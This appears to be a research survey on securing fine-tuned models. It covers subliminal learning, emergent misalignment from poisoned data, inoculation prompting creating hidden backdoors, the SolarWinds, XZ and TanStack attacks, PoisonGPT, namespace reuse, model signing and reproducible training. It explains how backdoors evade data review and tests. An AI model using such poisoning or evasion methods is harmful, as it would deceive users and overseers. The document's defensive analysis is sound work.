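In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that earlier work had also transmitted misaligned behaviour, and had used code and worked mathematics as well as numbers. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model paraphrase ordinary text, and filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. After training on the rest, the student model's preference for the teacher's favourite animal rose by up to 19 percentage points. The preference transferred even when the text explicitly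 contradicted it.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. They also gave a mathematical argument that if teacher and student begin with the same weights, under certain conditions a training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. For a time, these results suggested that subliminal learning required a shared base model.

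The requirement that teacher and student share a base model now looks too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students using small research models whose starting weights and original training data they could vary. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and data order, 19% of students did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Sharing a base model therefore still makes a very large difference, at least when the data consists of numbers. That advantage largely disappeared when students learned directly from the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

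Fine-tunes on a hub normally share a base model with many others. When a publisher generates training data with someone else's fine-tune of a popular model and then trains the original model on that data, the shared base creates the conditions under which the new model is most likely to pick up the fine-tune's traits.

The effect is fragile in some respects. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights, which is why they call it an artefact of LoRA. Tang and colleagues produced it by training all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million of them, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary. The system prompt mattered even more. Nief and colleagues trained one student under a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's usual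 one. This makes the trait less likely to appear by chance, but the system prompt also acts as a trigger, so a tester who used the wrong one would miss the trait.

The numbers carry a signal that a person wouldn't notice by reading them. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers drawn with the same frequencies, and the Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92% of the original preference. Students from another model family acquired only 5 to 36%. A statistical test might find such a pattern if the reviewer could compare the lists with those from a clean teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced the effect to a single direction in the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. Erasing that direction while the teacher wrote its lists removed almost all of the transfer. But *Defence against the dark arts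 of distillation* (2026) points out that existing methods for finding or blocking these signals require knowing which trait to look for.

A reviewer can therefore read every training example, correctly judge each one harmless, and still approve a dataset that will make a model misaligned. Reading the data remains worthwhile, because it would catch the poisonous recipes and, with some expertise, the insecure code. For model-generated data, though, it may be more useful to know which model generated it and whether anyone has tested that model.

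### How little bad data it takes

The alternative to reading the data is testing the finished model, but one small experiment suggests that asking it questions may not be sensitive enough. The author, who published the experiment as a forum post and calls the conclusions exploratory, trained adapters for two Llama models, one with three billion weights and one with eight billion. The training data mixed good medical advice with the bad advice from Turner and colleagues' work. The share of bad advice, or dose, was 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100%.

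The author ran the same prompts through each of these models and through one trained only on good advice, then compared their activations at layer 12. At a dose of 5%, the activations had moved 28% as far from the clean model's as they did at the full dose, and at 10% they had moved 45% as far.

The answers changed only at much higher doses of bad data. On 400 open-ended questions, judge models flagged a meaningful share of answers only when all the data was bad. An AI agent then repeatedly rewrote the questions to catch misalignment at lower doses. The best new questions made the model choose between fixed options, raised the stakes, or gave it an excuse to relax its standards. They began to detect misalignment when 50% of the data was bad, which was still well above the dose that produced the earlier change.

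The experiment doesn't establish that activations would make a good detector. Two clean adapters trained on different good advice would also differ from each other, but the post doesn't report by how much, so it's unclear how many clean adapters a threshold at the 5% level would flag. The comparison also used a clean twin trained on good advice, which a downloader wouldn't have, although they could compare the adapter with its base model. A shift in activations also doesn't necessarily indicate misalignment, since a model that has seen 5% bad medical advice may have learned only to give a little bad medical advice. *An Emergent Mirage* tracked other internal measures during training and found that they did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

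Dubiński and colleagues found something similar with different models and data, which makes the late response of the behavioural tests easier to believe. But in their experiments, the right cue revealed misalignment with as little as 5% insecure code in the training mix. Part of the gap in the forum experiment may therefore come from questions that were too unlike the training data.

### Defences during training

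A publisher can take steps during training to prevent emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues compared five such steps on Qwen models, using the insecure code and bad advice about law, medicine and security. The two most effective each reduced misalignment by about 95% on average in a model with seven billion weights. With the bad legal advice, for example, misaligned answers fell from 25.3% to about 1%.

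One of the two adds a direction associated with evil behaviour to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the added direction already makes the bad examples more probable, training pushes the weights less towards that behaviour. The method worked well with ordinary fine-tuning but badly with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. There, a small model that should have improved from 66% to 91% on mathematics problems did not improve.

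Another method mixes ordinary, helpful examples into the training data, equal to about 5% of the dataset. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that aligned models predict much better than misaligned ones do. This method interfered least with learning, and they recommend it overall. A third method penalises the model for departing from its original predictions. It also reduced misalignment but stopped the model from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols, a task that requires unusual answers.

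These percentages come from the standard eight questions, each in three formats, and the work on conditional misalignment suggests they may miss misalignment that appears only with certain cues. Dubiński and colleagues tested simpler ways of adding good data, during and after the bad training. These removed most of the visible misalignment, but the right cue could still bring some out. After 10,000 good examples, 0.41% of answers under the coding prompt were still misaligned.

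Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem with inoculation prompting, another method that Kaczér and colleagues compared. The publisher trains the model with a system prompt that accounts for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves the prompt out when the model is in use. Dubiński and colleagues applied this method to the Hitler data, using a prompt about playing an unexpected character. In nine of ten training runs, the persona almost disappeared without the system prompt. When they restored the prompt and asked the model's name in the special format, nearly all the answers contained "Hitler". Prompts with similar wording also brought the persona back at substantial rates, including one that told the model *never* to adopt an unexpected character.

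A publisher who used this method in good faith could therefore turn misalignment that an ordinary test might catch into a backdoor that the same test would miss. A downloader can't tell from the finished weights which defence the publisher used, if any, and would have to repeat the training to confirm it.

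## What SolarWinds and XZ Utils showed about trusted software

People who install ordinary software also receive a finished program and rarely see how its publisher made it. Programmers write source code, which a build system turns into files a computer can run. The publisher usually adds a digital signature, a number computed from the finished file and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly that file. This check did not protect users of SolarWinds' software in 2020 or of XZ Utils in 2024. Model hubs could most easily adopt the defences that became more common after those attacks.

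### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a suite of network-management tools used by many large companies and much of the US government. According to the company's timeline, reported by KrebsOnSecurity (2021), attackers entered its development environment on 4 September 2019. They soon began testing whether they could add code to Orion unnoticed.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the tool the attackers used, which ran on a build server. When a build of Orion started, the tool swapped one source file for a version containing a backdoor, in the older sense of code that gives an outsider secret access to a computer. It put the original file back when the build ended. The attackers took care not to make the build fail, since a failure would have led the developers to investigate. Microsoft found that a few harmless-looking lines in the finished product called a backdoor of almost 4,000 lines.

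The SolarWinds attackers added their backdoor during the build. A reviewer who read the stored source code would have found nothing wrong, and the builds finished normally. SolarWinds then signed the result with its legitimate certificate, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed. Google Cloud lists several malicious updates signed between March and May 2020 and posted on the official update site. A customer who used only that site and checked every signature would still have installed the backdoor. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a malicious update, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The attackers then spied on a smaller group of valuable targets.

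The SolarWinds attack was discovered through the damage it caused. In November 2020, about eight months after the first signed malicious update, the security company FireEye detected an intruder in its own systems. It later told SolarWinds that Orion was compromised. SC Media reports that SolarWinds also found two earlier customer support inquiries that, in hindsight, seemed related to the attack.

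### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is free compression software that most Linux systems include. On some of them, the program that handles remote logins over SSH loads the XZ library, liblzma. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reports that versions 5.6.0, released in late February 2024, and 5.6.1, released on 9 March, contained malicious code that could compromise those logins.

The attacker split the code between two places. Most of it was in the public source repository, disguised as compressed test files, which *Re* (Patrakov, 2024) identified by name. One was labelled as a corrupt file, which a compression project could reasonably use for testing. Another part, which extracted the hidden code during the build, was only in the release archives, the packaged source code that Linux distributions download and build. Someone who read the repository would have seen unreadable test files but no code that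 used them maliciously.

The malicious code in XZ Utils came from the account of a trusted co-maintainer, who could change the code and publish releases. Andres Freund, the engineer who discovered the attack, thought it unlikely that someone had hacked the account, because its owner had discussed supposed fixes for the resulting errors on several mailing lists (quoted in Delalande, 2024, *Re*). Liguori (2024), in *Re*, inferred that the attacker also held the project's signing key. If so, a valid signature showed only that the archive came from the attacker. The distributions' build systems worked correctly, but they compiled the malicious code they had received.

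Freund was a database developer, not a security analyst, according to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he says he had noticed odd symptoms on Debian Linux over several weeks. Logins were using a lot of processor time, and a tool that checks for memory errors was reporting problems. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the fault to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, about a month after the first malicious release.

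The slow logins that exposed the XZ Utils backdoor have no obvious counterpart in a fine-tune. An adapter with a backdoor performs the same number of multiplications per token as a clean adapter of the same size, whether or not the trigger is present. Users would have to notice a bad answer, and they might well attribute it to the ordinary unreliability of language models.

### Reproducible builds, provenance and public logs

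A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same inputs gets the same file, bit for bit. This becomes a defence when independent parties run the build and compare results. If someone had rebuilt Orion from its stored source code on a clean machine, the backdoor would have shown up as a difference between the files. But Orion is closed source. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* points out that the owner of closed-source code must either show it to outside rebuilders, which is often unacceptable, or run several independent build systems in-house, which is probably too expensive.

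Rebuilding would have done less against the XZ attack, because a distribution that rebuilt from the malicious archive would have produced the same malicious program every time. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the part of the attack that existed only in the archive, but release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference alone would not have caused alarm.

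SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a community framework for recording how software was made. Its first version came out in June 2021, and a US executive order on cybersecurity led to minimum standards for software that the government uses. SLSA's *Build* sets out three levels above zero:

- Level 1 requires provenance, a record of who built the package, by what process and from what source. Anyone can forge it easily.
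- Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the provenance, which protects against tampering after the build.
- Level 3 requires the service to stop builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps. This protects against tampering during the build.

SLSA's *Supply chain threats* uses SolarWinds as its example of an attack on the build process and argues that the higher SLSA levels would have made the attack harder. For XZ Utils, the main benefit would have come from refusing any archive that a hosted service had not built from the public repository. The co-maintainer would then have had to commit all the malicious material where others could see it. Version 1.2 of SLSA adds separate levels for source code, which record, for example, whether a project followed its review rules.

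A third defence is a public log of every signature or every file's hash. The Go programming language has such a database, and SLSA's *Mapping to real-world ecosystems* explains that it guarantees every user the same file for a given address. An attacker therefore can't quietly send one victim a special copy, and a publisher who watches the log can spot a release they did not make. A log would have helped little against the SolarWinds or XZ Utils attacks, because the malicious files went to everyone and came from the usual signer.

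### The TanStack attack of May 2026

By 2026 many publishers on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, had adopted signed provenance. One was TanStack, an open-source project whose libraries many web developers use. On 11 May an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware stole passwords and access keys from anyone who installed it and used them to spread to other packages. The attack eventually affected more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

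The attacker published the packages without needing a maintainer's password. Anyone can propose a change to TanStack's code, and an automated size check ran the proposed code before a maintainer had approved it. That code left malicious files in a cache that the project's release process also used. When the release process next ran, those files took its temporary publishing credential and uploaded the packages directly to npm.

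All the packages had valid provenance that named the correct repository, branch and release process. Some reports said they met SLSA Level 3, but SLSA (2026) replies in its analysis of the attack that npm's provenance meets only Level 2, and that a Level 3 build service would have prevented the cache poisoning. That defence is fair, but it means users had to know which level a valid signature represented. SLSA accepts that valid provenance did not protect anyone here. An independent rebuild on separate machines would have protected users, because its output would not have matched the malicious packages.

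Discovery was much faster than in the earlier cases. TanStack's *Postmortem*, reposted by traeai, estimates that outside researchers raised the alarm about 20 minutes after the packages appeared. StepSecurity, one of the companies involved, credits an AI tool that analyses new packages (*TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, Kurmi, 2026). TanStack itself had no alert on its own releases, although both release runs had ended in failure. The postmortem calls that lucky, since the malware happened to break the project's tests and a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Removal took longer because npm does not let publishers delete packages that others depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm to do it.

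Attackers used valid provenance again within weeks. On 1 June, according to Unit 42, someone used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to bypass code review and add malware to at least 32 of the company's packages. The packages' provenance was accurate because Red Hat's own process had built them. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another case in September. In October, researchers disclosed a flaw in the link between packages and the repositories allowed to publish them. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that anyone could have published to more than 1,500 packages by claiming abandoned repository names. GitHub, which owns npm, now cancels such links after 48 hours if nobody has validated them, according to *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable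 to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026).

Provenance still makes some attacks harder. An impostor who uploads a package with a familiar name cannot produce a record tying it to the real project's repository. The counterfeit Qwen2 models on Hugging Face would have failed that check. Provenance gives no protection when the attacker is inside the real project.

### What carries over to fine-tunes

These defences work best when people can read the source code, repeat the build and identify the malicious change after something goes wrong, but fine-tunes have only a partial equivalent of each.

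SLSA's *Guiding principles* recommends trusting code over individuals because "Code is static and analyzable." The nearest thing to source code for a fine-tune is its base model, training data and training script together. A reviewer can read the script like any other program. They can also read the data, but subliminal learning and implicit backdoors show that they can't count on it to reveal what the model will learn. Nobody can read the base model's weights like this. XZ's disguised test files were a little like those weights, since they were opaque data stored among readable source code. But once investigators knew where to look, they could extract ordinary program code from the files, whereas weights contain none.

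Signed provenance is easier to apply to models. Developers can already sign model files, and a hosted training service could sign a record of the base model, data and script it used. This record would help an auditor find crude poisoning, such as the recipes with toxic ingredients, because the publisher could no longer describe one dataset and train on another. But it would have the weakness that TanStack exposed. If an attacker slipped bad examples into the data before training, the service would accurately record that it had trained on them.

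Repeating the build is harder. A second training run costs about as much as the first and usually produces slightly different weights unless the publisher has closely controlled the hardware, software and random seeds. Ordinary software has milder versions of this problem. In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *"Reproducible build" definition in OpenSSF glossary*, one participant noted that a build's inputs may become unavailable or too costly to obtain. The steps after training are easier to repeat because merging an adapter into its base model and converting the result to GGUF are both fixed calculations. A hub could redo them and compare the files, allowing for rounding, which would catch a publisher who altered a model while claiming only to have converted it. Even an exact repeat of the training would show only that the declared data produced the file. If the data teaches a backdoor, the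 rebuilt model will contain it too, just as a rebuild from the malicious XZ archive would have.

The third difference matters most after an attack. At SolarWinds, investigators could isolate the malicious lines and read what they did. XZ users could return to a version before 5.6.0, and TanStack's users could search their computers for a file the attacker had added. In each case the publisher could remove the malicious code and keep the rest of the program. In a fine-tune, the backdoor and the useful skill share the same weights, so going back to the base model removes both.

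Someone who finds the trigger for a backdoor in an adapter can publish it, and others can try it on their own copies, including merged copies whose hashes no longer match the original. A successful test would show that a copy has that backdoor, but not whether it has others.

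## Signing models with the OpenSSF standard

A signature on a model lets a downloader check who published it and whether anyone has changed it since. The main standard for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the project. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) explain that users of hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face cannot tell whether an uploaded model is the one that came out of training, or trace it back to its creator.

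### Making and checking a signature

The publisher runs the signing program on the folder that contains the model:

1. The program computes a hash of every file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer (the file that defines how text becomes tokens). It can hash very large files in pieces.
2. It lists the path and hash of each file in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
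4. It saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

To check the model, a user's copy of the program verifies the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. If anyone has altered even one weight, the hashes differ and the check fails.

Signing the whole folder lets users detect changes to files that many publishers leave unsigned. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and that signing everything is rare on open hubs. If a model's chat template is in a separate file, an attacker could replace it without invalidating a signature on the weights, but an OMS signature over the folder would no longer match. However, the program has an option to ignore files not listed in the manifest,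 and a user who turned it on would get no warning if someone had added a malicious script.

The publisher can sign with a private key or a company certificate, but anyone who steals the key can sign malicious models. The default method therefore uses Sigstore, a set of open-source tools and services that removes the need to keep a key. The publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the account to a new key. The program signs the model, discards the key, and records the signature and certificate in a public log that nobody can edit. Like the logs described earlier, this log can expose unauthorised releases, including those by insiders, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*.

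To check a Sigstore signature, the user must enter the identity they expect, such as the publisher's email address, and the login provider. They have to learn that identity from a source they trust, because the check can only confirm that the signer matches what they entered.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends signing models as early as possible, since an insider could alter one between training and publication. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also advises hubs to check signatures after upload, and users to check them after downloading and again just before loading the model.

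### Versions and adoption

Version 1.0 of the signing software came out on 4 April 2025, and the project published the signature format as OMS on 25 June. In version 1.0, when a check failed, the command-line tool also reported that it had passed, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. Version 1.0.1 fixed this serious bug. Version 1.1.1, released on 10 October 2025, was still classed as alpha in its package listing.

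Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026, describes a serious flaw in Sigstore that could have let an attacker who stole a single login token keep making valid signatures in the victim's name indefinitely, despite the ten-minute limit. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for the flaw on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported it.

NVIDIA has adopted the standard most fully. Since March 2025, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalog includes Meta's Llama 3.1, but NVIDIA's signature confirms that NVIDIA published this copy, not that Meta trained it.

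Checking one of these signatures by hand takes several steps. For models that run in NVIDIA's ready-made containers, NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to find a 64-character profile ID, use it to look up a version tag, download the model, signature and certificate separately, and then run the check. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that users generally still have to set up such checks themselves, although some software can run them automatically on company servers.

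Kaggle, Google's model hub, has tried a simpler approach. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that the standard has been integrated into Kaggle, but it describes a prototype in which the hub signed each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, then checked the signature and displayed the result. IBM signs its Granite models with a Sigstore identity and calls the feature experimental.

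Hugging Face does not appear to require or check OMS signatures. Sigstore's launch post mentions Hugging Face only as a hub that could adopt the software. A publisher can upload a signature to the hub as an ordinary file, but users must know to look for it. The hub does support signatures on individual changes to a repository. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) had to rely on the hub's own display of which of these signatures were valid, because Hugging Face did not then publish its users' public keys.

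### PoisonGPT

Two demonstrations on Hugging Face show what signatures could prevent. In 2023 Mithril Security, which was developing a tool to prove where models come from, uploaded an altered copy of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, explains that the company created an account called EleuterAI, without the "h", and gave the model its usual name.

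Huynh and Hardouin used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to make the model answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, while it answered other questions normally. ROME makes a rank-one change to the weights, the same form of change as a rank-1 LoRA adapter. On ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin conclude that benchmarks can hardly detect such edits, though a test of toxic language was unlikely to detect a false claim about the moon landing. Hugging Face disabled the repository after they announced what they had done.

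If EleutherAI had signed GPT-J and a user had checked the download for EleutherAI's identity, Mithril's counterfeit would have failed the check. But Mithril could also have signed its copy under the misspelled name. The check would then have succeeded for a user who took the expected identity from the counterfeit's own page, and both models would have carried a "signed" badge.

To tell from a signature whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account, the user, or the hub on the user's behalf, must know which identity belongs to Meta. OpenSSF's case study says that signing means "no more guessing" about the source, which is true only under this condition. The Kaggle prototype restricts who can sign for an organisation, which stops others from signing under its exact name but not under a similar-looking one.

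### Reuse of deleted account names

Mithril's attack depended on a user overlooking a missing letter. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker could sometimes obtain the original name. Software usually fetches a model from Hugging Face by its owner's account name and the model's name. When an owner deleted an account, anyone could register the account name and upload a different model at the old address.

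A deleted model normally causes an error, which alerts its users. The danger is harder to notice when the owner first transfers the model to another account, for example after a company takeover, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one and existing software keeps working. If the old account is then deleted and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model at the old address takes priority over the redirect, and users receive it without any interruption.

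Saraf and Balassiano found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry each still offered several models from deleted Hugging Face accounts. For each service, they registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own computer. When the services deployed the models, the code gave the researchers access to the machines running them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose owners' names were available to register. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began daily scans for models with missing owners and blocked their deployment. In September 2025, they wrote that the general risk remained.

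A signature could have stopped this attack if Google had recorded the original publisher's signing identity and checked it at each deployment. The new owner of the account name could not have signed with the old owner's company email address. But a hub that used account names as signing identities, as the Kaggle prototype might, would have to prevent a new owner from inheriting the old identity. npm recently made a similar mistake. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) traces the flaw described earlier to permissions that referred to a repository by its reusable name instead of its permanent ID.

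Saraf and Balassiano recommend the simpler precaution of specifying a model's exact version by its commit hash. An attacker's repository would not contain that version, so the download would fail. The user still has to choose a good version, however. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a stored hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the user chose it, but not that it was ever the right file. A signature has the further advantage of letting a user accept updates from the same publisher without approving each new hash.

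### Corrupted models with valid signatures

In both demonstrations, the attacker pretended to be someone else. If a publisher trains a backdoor into a fine-tune and signs it under their own name, the model will pass every signature check, just as SolarWinds' malicious update did. So will a fine-tune that has become misaligned without its honest publisher's knowledge. The standard's supporters acknowledge this. CoSAI's paper states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and Google says users can trust a signed model, assuming nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

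A signature on the original model also doesn't cover later versions of it. Merging an adapter or converting a model to GGUF creates new files with new hashes, often made by someone other than the original publisher. Most GGUF files are also quantized, which means the converter stored the weights with fewer bits to save memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that if a dishonest converter adds a backdoor and signs the result, the signature is as valid as an honest converter's. Repeating the conversion, as suggested earlier, could expose the change.

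Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly, mainly because none described the computer and software settings used. The conversions were still often repeatable. For four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit.

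An inexact comparison is riskier. Untampered conversions on different computers can produce slightly different weights, and Liu and Tsai found that small changes to up to about 0.2% of a model's weights, or 16 million in a model with eight billion, could go undetected among those differences. A targeted edit evaded their statistical test. They also found that one compiler setting made the conversions match exactly on the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality, so hubs could reasonably ask converters to use it. An exact match would rule out tampering during conversion, but the original weights could still be unsafe.

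### Accountability for pseudonymous publishers

Supporters of signing argue that it is useful even though it cannot show that a model is safe. CoSAI proposes a "claimant model," in which a publisher signs statements about a model and users decide whose statements to believe. A statement might give the model's hash, describe how the publisher trained it, or report its score on a test. If a statement proves false, users can stop trusting whoever signed it. Statements about training are harder to verify than hashes, but the publisher cannot later deny having signed them.

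The basic OMS signature covers only the list of files and their hashes. In the 2025 proposal *OMS model signature and other attestations*, project contributor ralphbean argues for keeping other statements in separate signed files. An auditor could then add a test result after release without invalidating the original signature. However, the model's signature would also remain valid if someone deleted an unfavourable result, so users would have to insist on seeing particular results.

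Signatures can also help after an attack. In December 2024, attackers released malicious versions of software from Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition tools. Nesbitt's survey of package registries explains that the first versions came through the project's normal release process and had valid signed records. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, so it had no such records, which helped investigators tell the two batches apart. For a harmful fine-tune, a missing signature could suggest that someone had broken into the publisher's hub account. If the model was signed through Sigstore, the log could show other times the same identity had signed something, which would help a hub decide what to check next.

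Recalling the model would still be difficult. A hub can already find exact copies by their hashes, and a signature would help it find merged or converted copies only if whoever made them had kept a signed record of the original.

CoSAI's main sanction, loss of trust, has little effect on a publisher who can get a new Sigstore identity just by opening another Google or GitHub account. Signatures would not have deterred the attackers behind the Qwen2 counterfeits or the JFrog case, who already switched between accounts or names. Honest pseudonymous publishers have a reason to avoid Sigstore, because signing with a personal account can put their email address in a permanent public log. They can sign with their own key instead, which shows that two models came from the same person without revealing who that is.

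Signing would be most useful for pseudonymous publishers with an established following. The repositories in Liu and Tsai's sample came from only 61 publishers, so a fairly small number of keys would cover many of the most popular GGUF files. Users could detect a stranger who took over one of those accounts, and publishers who deliberately released a backdoor would risk their reputations. A company could also accept models only from signers it already knows, but it would then have to reject most of the adapters on Hugging Face, including good ones, and would still need to test the models it accepted.

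## Re-running or attesting a fine-tuning job

A publisher can sign a statement about how they trained a model, which CoSAI calls a provenance claim, but users have to trust that the statement is true. A reproducible build would let them check it. For a fine-tune, this would mean that anyone could repeat the training job from the stated base model, data and code and get the same weights.

### What has to be fixed

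To repeat a job exactly, a checker needs to match:

- the base model, identified by its hash because the names on hubs are unreliable
- every training example, with the same formatting and in the same order
- the random seeds, which shuffle the data and set the starting values of an adapter's A matrices
- the training code, its settings and the version of every library
- the type and number of processors
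- the order in which those processors add numbers together

The last item is the hardest to control, and good records do not solve the problem. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning, kept 437 run records listing the graphics card, driver and software versions, all read directly from the machine. Repeating a run with the same seed still did not give bit-identical results. The records also had a gap, because one seed ran on a 48 GB card that reported the same model name as the card the researchers had specified.

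### Why the same job gives different weights

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16, a common training format, can represent only the even whole numbers. Computing (256 + 1) + 1 therefore gives 256, because rounding removes each 1, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Programs usually add in a more precise format, which makes these errors smaller but does not eliminate them.

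Each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of products, and a GPU splits the sum among many parallel threads. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that a model's outputs can vary with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size (how many examples the model processes at once). Two runs on the same machine can also differ. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists two causes: software that tries several algorithms before picking one, and operations in which threads add their results in whatever order they finish.

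*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further differences between makes of hardware. One chip may round a × b + c once and another twice. Apple's GPUs treat the very smallest numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them. The same seed also produces different random numbers on different platforms.

These differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because each training step starts from the result of the one before. *Reproducible by Seed?* cites earlier work in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a very different final model.

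PyTorch has a deterministic mode that removes the variation between runs on one machine. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, this mode made repeated training runs bit-identical without added overhead, but they diverged from an ordinary run within the first few steps. A publisher who trained in the ordinary mode would therefore have to retrain in deterministic mode to offer a repeatable job. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), PyTorch's guarantee covers only one release on one platform. The same paper reports that DeepSeek-V4's training system is deterministic from end to end, so deterministic training can work at very large scale.

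Training is much slower when it must give identical results on different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion weights using a library that enforces one order of addition and one rounding rule everywhere. Anyone can replay a step of the training on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or a Mac, and compare the result with a published hash. On the full cluster of 48 GPUs, training ran about five times slower than ordinary PyTorch. On a single eight-GPU machine, it was 6.8 times slower, or 12.2 times slower without 8-bit arithmetic, which recovered some of the speed.

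### The cost of repeating a small job

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Two of them compute the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights and 10 million training tokens, that makes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations.

This is close to an upper limit for LoRA, which can skip about a third of the work because the base weights stay frozen. Donaghy and colleagues measured ordinary PyTorch at 40.5% of a nominal 10¹⁵ operations per second on each H100 GPU, or about 4 × 10¹⁴. At that speed, one GPU would finish the job in 1,050 seconds, or about 18 minutes.

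Ten million tokens is enough for many fine-tunes. The insecure-code dataset that caused emergent misalignment has 6,000 examples, which would come to 6 million tokens even at 1,000 tokens each. If each of the roughly 200 new Qwen derivatives per day were a ten-million-token job, three GPUs could repeat them all. With Gensyn's slowest method, the hub would need about 30 GPUs. A large job, such as training a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens, would occupy one GPU for 12 days.

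A hub could therefore afford to repeat small jobs, but unless the publisher had used deterministic software on matching hardware, it would have to decide how close a match was close enough. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a measure from earlier work. Write W₀ for the weights at the start of a stretch of training, W for the weights the publisher reports at its end, and Ŵ for the weights the checker gets:

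error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

The bars stand for the overall size of a difference, so the formula compares the disagreement with the distance the weights moved during training. The checker accepts the stretch if the error is below a chosen limit.

Any limit that allows for rounding differences leaves room for tampering. For GGUF conversions, Liu and Tsai found that a targeted edit could hide among ordinary rounding differences. The evidence on training is more encouraging. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest weight changes that would plant a backdoor or force a wrong answer, and found that these were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. The rounding errors grew with the number of steps recomputed, which is a reason to compare short stretches of training instead of only the final weights.

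For small jobs, the hub could avoid the comparison by training the model itself. The publisher would submit the data and settings, and the hub would publish the resulting weights, much as Linux distributions compile programs from source. These weights would differ slightly from the publisher's, so the publisher would need to test them before release. Users would also have to trust the hub's training system, and attackers do target such systems, as they did when they compromised TanStack's release process.

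### Proof of training data

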